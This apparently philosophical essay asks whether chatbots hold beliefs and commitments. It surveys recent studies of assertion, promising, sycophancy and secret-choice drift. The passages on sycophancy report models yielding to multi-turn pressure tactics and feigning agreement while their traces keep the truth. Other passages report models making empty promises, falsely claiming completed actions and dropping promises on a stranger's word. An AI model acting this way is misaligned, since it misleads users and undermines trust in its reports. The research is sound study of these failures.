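He argues that a language model has the penthouse without the floors below. It can state premises and derive conclusions. But people also have to decide which premises to adopt, which goals to pursue and whether to act on their conclusions, and for this they rely on needs and practical abilities they share with other animals. The drawing that accompanies his paper shows the penthouse floating on a flimsy network of linguistic associations.

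The argument is weakest in steps 4 and 5. Frankish allows that a player of the chat game may have further desires that serve the main one, but only desires to produce particular pieces of text. Yet he agrees that someone playing against the chess computer should ask whether it wants to capture a bishop. By the same reasoning, a model that wants to play the chat game well might want to give the user a true answer, because the game rewards truthful replies, and that would be quite close to wanting to inform her.

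### Agents that act on their own conclusions

Frankish considers whether his argument implies that people are players of the chat game too. He replies that it might if we knew only what people said. But their talk is closely connected to everything else they do, and a wish to chat would not explain most of that. This reply supported his position better when chatbots only exchanged text.

Suppose an agent spends three hours investigating why a shop's website charges some customers twice. It notes that the payment form is probably sending each order twice, changes the relevant code and runs a test. The double charges continue, so it deletes the note and starts checking the database. An observer who assumes that the agent wants to stop the double charges can easily predict that it will run the same test again after its next change. Assuming only that it wants to produce cooperative text would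 be little help in predicting this. By Frankish's own predictive standard, the agent seems to have more than one desire.

Someone could reply that the goal belongs to the shop's owner. In Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026), the philosopher Tom Cochrane accepts that agents form complex and unexpected sub-goals but argues that these mean nothing apart from the aims that people set. A footballer's attempt to run past a defender would likewise be pointless if she had no interest in scoring. Cochrane thinks that genuine agents have goals because they care about things, and that caring grows out of the processes by which living beings keep themselves alive. He may be right about caring, but an agent can rely on a premise without having chosen the project it serves. A bookkeeper with no interest in her employer's business still relies on last year's figures to prepare this year's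 accounts.

It therefore matters whether agents rely on the conclusions they write down. Wang (2026) tested this with models playing poker in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*. In one set of games, each agent had to state its decision before making its move. The move contradicted the stated decision only 0.7 per cent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4 per cent for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

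The agents followed their own premises less consistently. In another set of games, they had to write down their estimated chance of winning, the chance they would need to justify staying in, a rule for deciding, and the decision. In one hand, Claude put these chances at 42 and 16.7 per cent. Its rule was to raise the bet if the first was more than five points higher than the second, but it only matched the previous bet, explaining that its hand was of "marginal strength". Mistakes like this, in which a wrong decision followed sound estimates and a correct rule, made up about a third of Claude's classifiable errors but only 8 per cent of DeepSeek's.

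Of the 218 decisions in which Claude broke the rule it had just stated, 99.5 per cent erred on the side of caution. Bad arithmetic would have produced errors in both directions, so Claude probably had a leaning towards caution that overrode the rule. Wang found that telling Claude to apply the rule mechanically cut these mistakes from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of decisions. People do something similar when they resolve not to eat crackers and then eat them, which Frankish explains as a conflict between two levels of belief and desire. If that explanation also fits Claude, then there is something like a lower level of belief and desire beneath its explicit reasoning, though it is very different from the needs of a living creature.

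Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found further evidence that written reasoning guides action. They studied agents moving around simple grid worlds described in text. When they took the reasoning from one decision, inserted it into another and made the agent act, its action followed the inserted reasoning. Changing the agent's internal activity while it reasoned had much less effect.

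This result also shows that an agent that acts on whatever reasoning is in its context may not distinguish the premises it has adopted from those someone else put there. It relies on both, whereas a person who finds a page of someone else's reasoning on her desk can read it without adopting its premises. A superbelief requires the believer to take the commitment to be her own, so an agent that works for hours does not clearly have superbeliefs, though it comes much closer than the chatbots Frankish had in mind.

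*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) proposes a more general test that does not depend on written reasoning. It involves asking a model many different questions about the same case and checking whether a single number, representing how strongly the model believes something, is enough to reconstruct its answers. If it is, the answers fit together, and the model acts as though it relies on one belief throughout.

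### Giving and asking for reasons

The philosopher Robert Brandom treats commitment as a social status. As *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) explains, he sees conversation as a game of giving and asking for reasons. A speaker who asserts something takes on a commitment, and her listeners keep score of what she is committed to and whether she is entitled to it. If a woman tells her neighbour that the bridge is closed, she is also committed to the claim that he can't drive across it. If he asks how she knows, she can show that she is entitled to her claim by saying she saw the barrier.

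The strength of a claim should match the speaker's grounds for it. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) uses Brandom's account to explain why overstatement is harmful. If a text presents a tentative finding as settled, readers are licensed to build on it, and they may draw many conclusions that nobody holds the writer to account for. A chatbot that writes in a uniformly confident tone can easily have this effect.

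Being answerable to others is a natural requirement for asserting something, but too strong a one for having an opinion. The woman who privately opposes the street closure has an opinion before she tells anyone. A follower of Brandom could reply that she must at least be able to give reasons if asked. That is more plausible, but it requires an ability rather than a social status, and chatbots have that ability to a considerable degree.

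Whether chatbots can assert anything is a separate dispute. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) sorts theories of assertion into four groups, according to whether they define it by its norms, its effects, its causes or the commitments that come with it. It encourages philosophers to look for a less human-centred notion of assertion that could fit AI systems. Most of the recent debate is instead about how far chatbots meet the existing standards.

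One of those standards is that a speaker who asserts something represents herself as believing it. This is why it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves could be true. The philosopher G. E. Moore drew attention to such sentences. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 models understand what is wrong with them. Like people, the models generally judged these sentences to make less sense than ordinary ones but more sense than outright contradictions. They accepted such a sentence much more often when the speaker was reading its first half aloud from a worksheet and adding her own comment. With reasoning turned on, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points, compared with 6 for ordinary sentences.

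However, the models did not seem to work this out by thinking about the speaker. When Zheng and colleagues asked them what a person could say in various situations, they answered that she could assert only what she believed. But when asked in which situations she could have said a Moorean sentence, they included one in which, by their earlier answers, she would never have said it. In their reasoning traces, the models often named Moore and applied a remembered rule. The researchers conclude that models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. That is a fair reading of how models judge other speakers, but it leaves open whether they follow the requirement themselves, since many people avoid such sentences without being able to explain why.

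### Could anyone sanction a chatbot?

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that a system can assert things only if it meets two requirements. First, its outputs must have the function of describing how things are. The outputs of a bare text predictor lack this function, though further training for accuracy may supply it. Second, those it talks to must be able to sanction it. People who often say false things lose credibility, and this penalty helps keep speakers honest.

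Speakers can be sanctioned in this way only if listeners keep track of their credibility, they are sensitive to changes in it, and losing it is bad for them. Butlin and Viebahn think that the first condition holds for chatbots and that the second may hold for some, because human ratings shape them in training. But they deny that chatbots have interests, and therefore that anything can be bad for them. They compare these chatbots to a thermometer that has a button for people to press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to losing credibility, but it would be odd to say that anyone had punished it or that it had been asserting the temperature.

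Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, reply that this treats assertion as too all-or-nothing. When someone asks a toddler what she did today and she answers "zoo!", her answer is more than a noise but not clearly an assertion that she went to the zoo. She partly understands her words, responds to correction, and has some grasp of what other people know. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion, and they think chatbots do something similar, with a different mixture of strengths. Unlike the thermometer, chatbots defend their claims when challenged, explain them, mostly avoid contradicting them in the next sentence, and withdraw them when shown to be wrong.

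Williams and Bayne quote Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, who doubt that it makes sense to call something a speech act to some degree. Promising and betting do seem all-or-nothing, since a man has either bet ten pounds on a horse or he hasn't. But children learn to do these things gradually, and a four-year-old's promise to tidy her room may be a borderline case.

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) suggests that users are taking part in make-believe, and that a chatbot's outputs have meaning only within the fiction. Williams and Bayne compare this to children treating a cardboard box as a fire engine. They object that Mallory's view leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator, whereas chatbots seem closer to human speakers in substance, not just in appearance.

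Proto-assertion describes conversations with chatbots more convincingly because it takes account of the reasons and retractions they provide. But it doesn't remove the problem about interests. A toddler will grow up to care about her reputation, whereas losing a user's trust does a chatbot no obvious harm, though the company that runs it may lose a customer.

### Does the operator answer instead?

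In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) defines an agent as accountable to a group if the group can ask it about its actions, discuss the answers with it and impose sanctions. Users can question a chatbot and argue with its answers, but only a person or a company seems open to sanctions. The philosopher Philip Nickel therefore holds that responsibility for what machines say lies with people or companies, or with nobody. He compares a machine to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to the shop for flour. The father is making the request, even though she says the words.

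The comparison fails for most of what chatbots say. The father knows what he has sent his daughter to ask for, but no one at the company has read the chatbot's reply about rent control or agreed with it. Williams and Bayne report a further problem that Butlin and Viebahn raised. If the chatbot is treated as a mere mouthpiece, the comparison ignores how much the chatbot contributes. If it is more like a deputy, the problem is different. A deputy decides for herself how to speak for someone else, so she makes her own claims about what that person thinks and has to answer for them.

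In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr imagines a future version of Amazon's Alexa that adapts to its owner over a year. If the owner orders chocolate and receives socks, Amazon owes him an apology, because his contract is with Amazon. But if Alexa mistakenly tells him that the sun is shining, it would be strange to resent Amazon, whose engineers neither controlled nor foresaw the remark. Someone is normally answerable to the hearer for an assertion, but here nobody seems to be. Löhr concludes that we must either deny that such systems speak at all or extend our notion of responsibility to include them, and he prefers the second option.

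His argument depends heavily on the imagined Alexa still learning, so that Amazon can excuse its mistakes as part of the process. A chatbot with fixed weights offers less of an excuse, since its developers can test it before release and estimate how often it will be wrong. But even a company that accepts full responsibility for harm can't fully replace a speaker who is committed to the claim. If a user asks why rent control is just, the chatbot can give reasons but has nothing to lose, while the company, which does have something to lose, probably has no view or reasons to offer.

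### A recommendation and its withdrawal

Suppose a decorator with a painful elbow asks a chatbot what to do. It recommends a steroid injection, explains that injections relieve pain quickly, and tells him that he can accept work from next month. He then pastes in a trial in which patients who had the injection were worse off after a year than those who didn't. The chatbot admits its mistake, recommends physiotherapy instead and promises to tell him if better evidence appears. (Both the conversation and the trial are invented.)

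Philosophers disagree about why a speaker should withdraw an honest mistake. *Honest but Wrong* (2026) cites John MacFarlane's view that a speaker must retract an earlier assertion if it is not true as assessed from her present position. By this standard, the chatbot was right to withdraw its recommendation. The table lists the chatbot's commitments on the assumption that it has no persistent memory and cannot act after its reply.

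| Commitment | Where it came from | During the conversation | After it closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give reasons for the injection | The first recommendation | Discharged, by citing quick pain relief | Nothing remains |
| Answer the trial or retract | The contrary evidence | Discharged, by retracting | Nothing remains |
| Correct the advice about work | It depended on the injection | Not discharged | Lapses |
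| Give reasons for physiotherapy | The new recommendation | Open if he asks | Lapses |
| Report better evidence | The promise | Impossible to keep | Was empty from the start |

"Lapses" here means only that the chatbot will no longer do anything about the commitment. A doctor who forgets a patient still owes him a correction, and a colleague can use the records to provide it. *Honest but Wrong* mentions a similar duty in American legal ethics, under which a lawyer must correct a false statement of fact she has made to a court. If the decorator turns down work because of his elbow, or accepts it and can't do it, he may reasonably feel that someone should have told him to reconsider. Only the operator could arrange this, for example by saving the conversation and having the system check it for advice that no longer holds.

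The promise fails for a different reason. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a commitment as something a debtor must do for a creditor under a certain condition and within a certain time, unless the creditor or some other arrangement releases the debtor. By this definition, the chatbot owes the decorator a message once better evidence appears. But it runs only when he writes to it, so it can't send that message on its own, and the promise was empty when it was made.

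Tang and colleagues sent models 293 requests to do something later, such as send a reminder. Four small open models, given no tools and no information about when they would run, failed in 45.9 per cent of replies by making an empty promise or claiming to have done something they hadn't. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4 per cent, mostly because it explained what it couldn't do, although it also judged the replies. Telling the small models that they ran only when the user wrote reduced their failure rate to 25 per cent. Empty promises therefore depend partly on the model and its set-up, and developers can reduce them without giving a model any memory.

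A promise is also made to a particular person, and only that person can release the promiser from it. Models don't always follow this rule. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested agents in simulated workplace chats. Smaller models kept promises even after the person they had promised said they didn't have to. Larger models, and those that reasoned first, dropped promises when anyone told them to. If the decorator's brother joined the conversation and told the chatbot to forget about the physiotherapy exercises it had promised to write out, it might comply.

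It is harder to tell whether the chatbot changed its mind about the injection. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) warns that a changed answer can come from recomputing the response, taking on a different role in the conversation or changing an internal commitment. The chatbot might have become an agreeable listener instead of an adviser, and tests under pressure can show how readily a model switches roles in this way. Its later advice would also be evidence. If the decorator asks for a recovery plan and the chatbot still puts an injection in the first week, it has retracted its recommendation in words only. If it builds the plan around physiotherapy and tells him not to accept work for next month, it is relying on its new answer.

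In that case, the chatbot has settled on physiotherapy for the rest of the conversation and is using that answer as a premise, as the woman does with her private decision about the street. But she will still oppose the closure the next morning, while the decorator may open a new conversation and find the chatbot recommending the injection again.

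## Do models keep to what they have said when challenged?

The decorator's chatbot withdrew its advice and recommended physiotherapy because he had shown it a trial. Suppose he had instead told it three times, with growing irritation, that it was wrong, and it had then apologised and made the same recommendation. Its final message might be identical in both conversations, but in the second it would have given way to pressure rather than revised its advice on evidence.

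Researchers call it sycophancy when a model gives in to this kind of pressure. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) sets two requirements for avoiding it. A model's answer should stay the same however forcefully someone asserts a view, and it should change when the relevant information changes. A model that never changed its answer would meet the first requirement but not the second, so it would not be standing by its claims in any useful sense.

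### What an ideal believer would do

Suppose that a question has two possible answers and a woman has confidence *p* in hers. An adviser who is right with probability *r*, and who has reached his answer independently, gives the other one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives her new confidence:

*p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r*]

If she starts at 0.8 and he is right 70 per cent of the time, her confidence should fall to 0.63, so she should keep her answer but hold it less firmly. If he is right 90 per cent of the time, it should fall to 0.31, and she should switch. If he is right half the time, his objection gives her no information, and she should ignore it. In general, she should switch only if *r* is greater than *p*. Her confidence shouldn't fall further if he repeats himself, because an objection made ten times by the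 same person is still one piece of evidence.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) compared models with this ideal. The researchers asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was correct for a given city. They then told it the answer and accuracy of another model, which they had invented. In some trials they left Gemma's first answer in its context, and in others they blanked it out.

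When the advice contradicted its first answer, Gemma switched 85 per cent of the time if that answer was hidden, but only 39 per cent if it was visible. Seeing its own answer raised its confidence by about 0.21, although this gave it no new information. The effect disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer was another model's. On an easy question about even numbers, Gemma usually rejected a wrong answer that the researchers had presented as its own, so it was not simply copying.

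Gemma also gave too much weight to disagreement. When its own answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice moved it by roughly the right amount. Gemma usually changed its answer even when the adviser was no better than chance, unless Gemma's initial confidence was above about 0.77. GPT-4o showed both tendencies too.

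These are older models, and the advice came with a stated accuracy, which real users seldom give. Still, the results count against the premise that a model stands by nothing it has said. Gemma favoured an answer more than an ideal believer would because the context marked the answer as Gemma's own, though this preference lasts only as long as the answer stays in the context.

### Hinges and the web of belief

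Some beliefs should hardly move under this sort of challenge. If someone is 0.999999 confident that the Earth is round, and an adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time denies it, their confidence should fall only to about 0.99999.

Wittgenstein thought that certain convictions, such as that one has hands, are not the kind of thing people weigh against evidence. People rely on them in deciding what counts as evidence for anything else. He compared them to the hinges of a door, which must stay fixed for the door to turn. W. V. Quine instead described a person's beliefs as a web. She can change a belief near the edge, such as one about a friend's address, without revising many others, but giving up a belief nearer the centre would force her to revise many more.

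A belief can be certain without being central. A man may be certain that he had porridge for breakfast, but almost nothing else he believes depends on it.

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether models have any such central commitments, using five propositions: 2 + 2 = 4, the Earth is not flat, evolution is true, the Apollo astronauts landed on the Moon, and Madrid is the capital of Spain. Arithmetic comes closest to a hinge, since all counting and measuring presupposes it. The claim about Madrid is the least central, though it is tied to what maps, textbooks and news reports contain.

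They predict that a model will keep a core belief when an argument seems to go against it, even if the model can't find the flaw in the argument. Suppose a user gets a model to accept a general principle and then points out that the principle rules out a round Earth. If the shape of the Earth is a core belief, the model should keep it and reconsider the principle. People often do this. For example, most people who hear a clever proof that motion is impossible, and can't answer it, still believe that they can move.

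### Twenty turns of pressure

Sokol and colleagues tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and eight successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each conversation opened with a falsehood, such as that the Earth is flat, which the model rejected. Up to twenty turns of pressure followed, of four kinds:

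- sceptical arguments that the model knows nothing and merely repeats patterns from data it can't check
- appeals to friendship or trust, which made agreement a test of loyalty
- attempts to turn the model's own earlier admissions against it
- criticism of how the model was arguing, in place of a reply to its arguments

None of these supplied any evidence about the Earth, the Moon or Madrid. The researchers tested each model on each proposition five times, each time in a new conversation and with random sampling turned off. A model counted as giving way if, in any of the five runs, it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement. It did not count as giving way if it admitted some uncertainty but still affirmed the truth, or if it agreed only for the sake of argument.

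All eight of the older models gave way, typically within three to eight turns, and social pressure was enough to make them do so. Several accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the user suggested that friends owe each other agreement.

The newer models resisted this much better. Some pointed out the contradiction the user was trying to create, rejected the premise behind it, and let the conversation fail rather than agree. They were more vulnerable to scepticism about whether they could claim to know things. A model would concede that its confidence only reflected its training data, then accept that this applied to factual claims too, and finally withdraw the claim in question. The most resistant models held out until the researchers stopped debating the claim and began to call the models' debating habits evasions. Sokol and colleagues found at least one approach that made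 each model give way.

In supplementary notes to an earlier version of the paper, Sokol and colleagues reported that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had held firm on all five propositions. The later result probably differs because the researchers went on to use harder challenges. The notes also report that Gemini 3 Pro declared evolution false under pressure but, when pressed to repeat this without caveats, refused and called its earlier agreement a mistake. According to the paper's methods section, each run stopped as soon as a model gave way, but according to the caption to its chart of results, every conversation continued for twenty turns. If some runs did stop early, the study could have missed recoveries like this one.

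### What one failure in five can prove

Counting a model as giving way if it does so in any run makes failures easy to find. If a model gave way in one conversation out of ten, and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one failure in five would be

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

A model that gave way once would then get the same score as one that gave way every time. The five runs were probably similar because random sampling was turned down, so they provide less evidence than five independent tests. The researchers were also looking for an approach that worked, and when a model resisted one, they tried another.

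A single failure is enough to show that these commitments can be broken, so the criterion suits that modest claim. It can't show how often models give way, and Sokol and colleagues don't claim that it does. They also didn't test any trivial facts for comparison. If a model takes fifteen turns to give up the claim that the Earth is round but only two to give up a claim about the height of a minor hill, it is protecting the more central belief, as we would expect from Quine's picture. That comparison would test more directly whether models have core beliefs than the search for a breaking point does.

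Suspending judgement is also a much smaller failure than endorsing a falsehood. A student who leaves a seminar on Descartes saying that she can't really know the Earth is round would count as having given way, but she would still expect her flight to Tokyo to arrive. None of the reported tests checks whether a model that has suspended judgement about the Earth's shape also stops treating the Earth as round, for example when asked to plan a route.

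Sokol and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested no people. They expect that people under the same pressure would more often concede the argument but keep the belief, and they note that no model did this at the point where it gave way. This is weak evidence, because a model that had done so would not have counted as giving way. Guessing how people would respond from how models do is also risky. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used a forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their minds. They asked eight models to judge the replies as if they were the person posting. The models' verdicts agreed with people's only slightly better than chance. People were more often persuaded by replies that introduced something new, while models were more often persuaded by replies that stayed close to the original post.

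The researchers also measured nothing inside the models, so they can't tell whether anything besides the output changed. And a model may have been playing along without saying so. After GPT-4o agreed that the Earth is flat, it described a sun circling overhead like a lamp in a vast room. Either a believer in a flat Earth or someone telling a story might elaborate in this way.

### Newer models, longer arguments

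A later study, *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), gives the frequencies that this one lacks. One model played a user who was sure of something false and never gave in. It chose from 24 tactics in response to the tested model's last message, in conversations of up to 25 turns. One set of 100 questions contained a false assumption, such as that traffic lights detect waiting cars by their weight. Another 100 asked for advice on the basis of a stereotype. Here, a model collapsed only if it asserted the falsehood as a general truth, in its own voice, so suspending judgement did not count.

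| Model | False assumption, within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false assumptions include the 2 to 8 per cent of questions on which the model got the fact wrong from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also did the scoring, though a human checker agreed with 88 of the 100 verdicts they checked. Even so, current models clearly abandon correct claims under persistent pressure, and a test that stops after a few turns would miss much of this. Emotional appeals worked best, weakening the model's position in 44 per cent of the turns that used them, compared with 20 to 26 per cent for other tactics.

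The questions concern more obscure facts than the shape of the Earth, so the results provide little evidence about hinges. They do show that how firmly models keep to their answers depends on the subject. The SPINE paper suggests this is because developers train models not to endorse stereotypes, while nothing in training teaches them to defend an ordinary fact against someone who keeps disputing it.

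Milder forms of sycophancy are widespread. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models, including those behind the leading chatbots as of September 2026, and every one gave users more considerations for their initial leaning than against it. It found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Opus 5 averaged 1.77 in Anthropic's own audit, which scored sycophancy from 1 (least) to 10 (most). That audit looked for unprompted praise, agreement and apology, and didn't test whether the models kept to their position in an argument.

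### Pleasing the user, or believing him?

When a model agrees with a user who challenges it, it may have changed its mind and come to treat the user's claim as true, or it may be saying something that it still treats as false.

Reasoning traces suggest that in long arguments models are going along with the user rather than changing their view. In SPINE, when DeepSeek gave in over a false assumption, its trace still contained the correct fact in 83 per cent of cases. The same was true of half of the collapses for which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a trace. In the conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek wrote in its trace that agreeing would be a lie and that it would add a correction, but its reply left the correction out. Traces don't fully show what produced an answer, but this one is hard to read as a sincere change of mind. It also strengthens the suspicion that some of the models Sokol and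 colleagues tested were going along with the user.

An experiment with single claims suggests the opposite. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic multiple-choice questions along with someone's endorsement of a wrong answer. The models agreed about as often when told that only an independent grader would see the reply, which suggests they weren't trying to please the user. They were also more easily swayed by an expert or a reference work than by the user, and when the two conflicted they tended to side with the better source. Shapira and colleagues conclude that this kind of sycophancy is largely a mistake in weighing evidence, in which models give too much weight to a bare assertion.

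Both findings could be right. When a user mentions once that he thinks the answer is C, he gives the model a little evidence, and the model may overrate it and revise its view too readily. By the twentieth turn of an emotional argument, he has offered nothing new for some time, so the model is more likely to be pretending to agree than misjudging the evidence.

### Is trained firmness a commitment?

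Developers can make models less likely to give way when challenged, but the methods they have tried often make the models less responsive to good evidence too. In Shapira and colleagues' comparison, Claude Opus 5 took up a user's suggestion in 21 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78 per cent. But Opus also resisted reliable sources, taking up their suggestions in only 27 per cent of cases, against 98 per cent for Sonnet, even though half of those suggestions were correct. Sycophancy and openness to good evidence also seem to depend on some of the same weights. When the researchers disabled 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy, out of the billions in a small open model, the model also became less willing to accept corrections from experts and reference works.

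Training a model to keep its answers when challenged can also make it less likely to correct its mistakes. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep correct answers when a user objected. On one set of fact-checking questions, it gave way 33 percentage points less often, but it also became about 50 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when shown evidence. The effects of such training vary a good deal between models. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026), it made GPT-4o-mini almost impossible to mislead but left Llama models nearly as easy to mislead as before.

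A low rate of giving way can also be misleading. In *BeliefScope*, Guo and Cui (2026) varied evidence and pressure separately around the same claim, such as that a patient should receive antibiotics. When they instructed small models to resist pressure, some held steady, but others moved away from the answer the user was pushing for. If a model recommends against antibiotics because the user demanded them, its answer still depends on the user's pressure.

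Models can be trained to hold firm more selectively. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, first trained a small Qwen model in the usual way, with rewards for resisting pressure and for accepting testimony. As they increased the weight on accepting testimony, the model went from never following a reliable source to following it 97 per cent of the time, but its rate of rejecting a source no better than chance fell from 85 per cent to zero. They then trained it on examples that stated how reliable each source was. It learned something close to the ideal rule, made the right choice in 84 per cent of cases, and required a more reliable source when its own answer was better supported. However, it accepted sources' claims about their own reliability, so a confident liar could still have fooled it.

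*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) tests another approach, which needs no retraining. The agent writes down its claims, evidence and confidence before it reads the user's reply, so that it can check the reply against them. Confidence ratings alone may not help, since Huang and colleagues found that asking older models for them made the models give in sooner.

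Firmness that comes from training can still be evidence of a belief. Sokol and colleagues accept that a commitment added late in training could be as central to a model as one it acquired earlier. They suggest testing whether the model also stays firm under kinds of pressure it was not trained to resist. In one such test, they told GPT-5.2 to be friendly and resumed the argument about the Moon landing. It eventually withdrew its claim and offered 50 per cent as a stand-in for having no view. They take this as a sign that its earlier firmness was a style of arguing and not a settled picture of the world. One persona and one proposition are thin evidence for such a general conclusion, and friendly people also let claims pass that they don't believe. Still, if an instruction about manner can change whether a model affirms a fact, its firmness about that fact depends partly on the manner it has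 been told to adopt.

To show commitment, a model would therefore have to hold its position when a user merely insists that it is wrong, give it up when offered a good reason, and act on whichever answer it ends up with. By that standard, a model stands by its claim that the Earth is round in much the way a person does if it defends the claim against a friend, a sceptic and a bully, and also uses it to plan a flight.

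Questions about rent control are harder to judge, because there is no answer key for how far a good argument should move anyone. A model trained never to back down would look more committed in every conversation. But if a random draw still decided which side it took, it would defend rent control throughout seven conversations out of ten and oppose it just as stubbornly in the other three.

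## Who would hold the view, the model, the character or the single conversation?

Ann and Raj open the same chatbot at the same moment and ask whether rent control is just. It tells Ann yes and Raj no. Over an hour of argument with each of them, the chatbot gives reasons for its answer, keeps to it when the user insists without giving an argument, and relies on it when the subject turns to evictions. If Ann and Raj are talking to one thing, it is contradicting itself, but if they are talking to two, each may be consistent.

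At least five things could hold the belief. The first is the model's weights, which every conversation shares. The second is a running copy, a particular set of chips that has loaded the weights and is doing the arithmetic. The third is the assistant character, the speaker that the model portrays. The fourth is a single conversation, meaning all the processing that produces the chatbot's side of one exchange, whichever machines carry it out. The fifth is a model together with one user's saved notes.

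| Candidate | What persists | What can change | Contradictions that count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Everything learned in training | Nothing, until developers retrain the model | Any between conversations, with any user |
| A running copy | The chips and the weights loaded on them | Which conversations it is handling | Any between the conversations it happens to handle |
| The assistant character | Traits and leanings that training produced | How it expresses them, and whether the model stays in character | Any between things said in character, in all conversations |
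| One conversation | The text so far, and what the network computes from it | Its position, as the text grows | Only those within that conversation |
| A system with notes | The notes and the weights | The notes, and the model if the operator replaces it | Those between notes, or between answers to the same user |

Whether a view lasts depends on whether it belongs to the model or to a single conversation. The leaning in the model's weights will be the same next month, while Raj's conversation may end today.

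### Playing a part

One influential proposal is that the character has beliefs only in the way that a character in a play has them. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing whatever part the hidden preface and the conversation so far suggest, which may be someone with firm opinions. On this account, the model behind the part has no beliefs of its own, "not even simulated versions", and no true voice that users could uncover by pushing it out of character.

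The role-play account changes how one describes a mistake. Suppose a model's training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and it tells a user that France are the champions. A person who said this would be sincerely wrong. On this account, the model is portraying a well-informed person speaking in 2018, and nobody holds the false belief.

A model is more like a performer in improvised theatre, who finds out who the character is by playing it, than an actor with a script. Shanahan and his co-authors therefore also call the model a simulator and its characters simulacra, and suggest that at any moment the model maintains many simulacra, each with some probability. Every new word makes some of them less likely. Before the first word of Ann's reply, the text fits both a character who supports rent control and one who opposes it, but after "Yes" the opponent is very unlikely.

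They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A person who plays fairly picks an object and sticks to it. A chatbot told to think of an object can play without picking one, as long as each answer fits the answers before it. If it has said that the object is man-made, fits in a pocket and isn't electrical, then a key, a coin and a comb are all still possible.

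When the user gives up, the chatbot says it was thinking of a key. The user then presses the button that regenerates the last reply, and this time the chatbot says it was thinking of a comb. If it had settled on the key at the start, it would have named the key again. It also couldn't have settled on the key in its internal activity, because the same text produces essentially the same activity each time.

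*Demystifying the oracle* (Tufino, 2026) turns the game into a classroom exercise. Students play up to ten questions, then go back to an earlier question and ask it again with the same history. In one game, Gemini 2.5 Flash had said its object was man-made. Asked 16 times whether the object was relatively small, the model answered yes 14 times and no twice. The game that continued from a yes ended with a lamp as the object, and the one that continued from a no ended with a car.

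The wavering over size is weaker evidence than the different endings. Someone who had a lamp in mind might hesitate over whether lamps are small, but she wouldn't then say that the object has four wheels and carries passengers.

### Asking for the secret after every answer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, measured how often a model's secret choice changes during a game. They gave a model ten numbers between 0 and 99, or ten things such as animals, and told it to choose one secretly. A second model then asked it questions. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which item it had chosen. The main game continued without this exchange.

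The drift rate is the share of turns at which the model named a different item from the one it had named before.

| Model | Drift rate, numbers | Drift rate, things |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| Seed-1.6 with reasoning | 29% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning | 54% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 71% | 33% |

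The named item changed at least once in nearly every game. The researchers turned off random sampling for the model with the secret wherever the service allowed, so sampling was not the main reason. GPT-4o never contradicted itself in its answers to the other player, so someone who followed only the main game would have had no reason to suspect that the item had changed.

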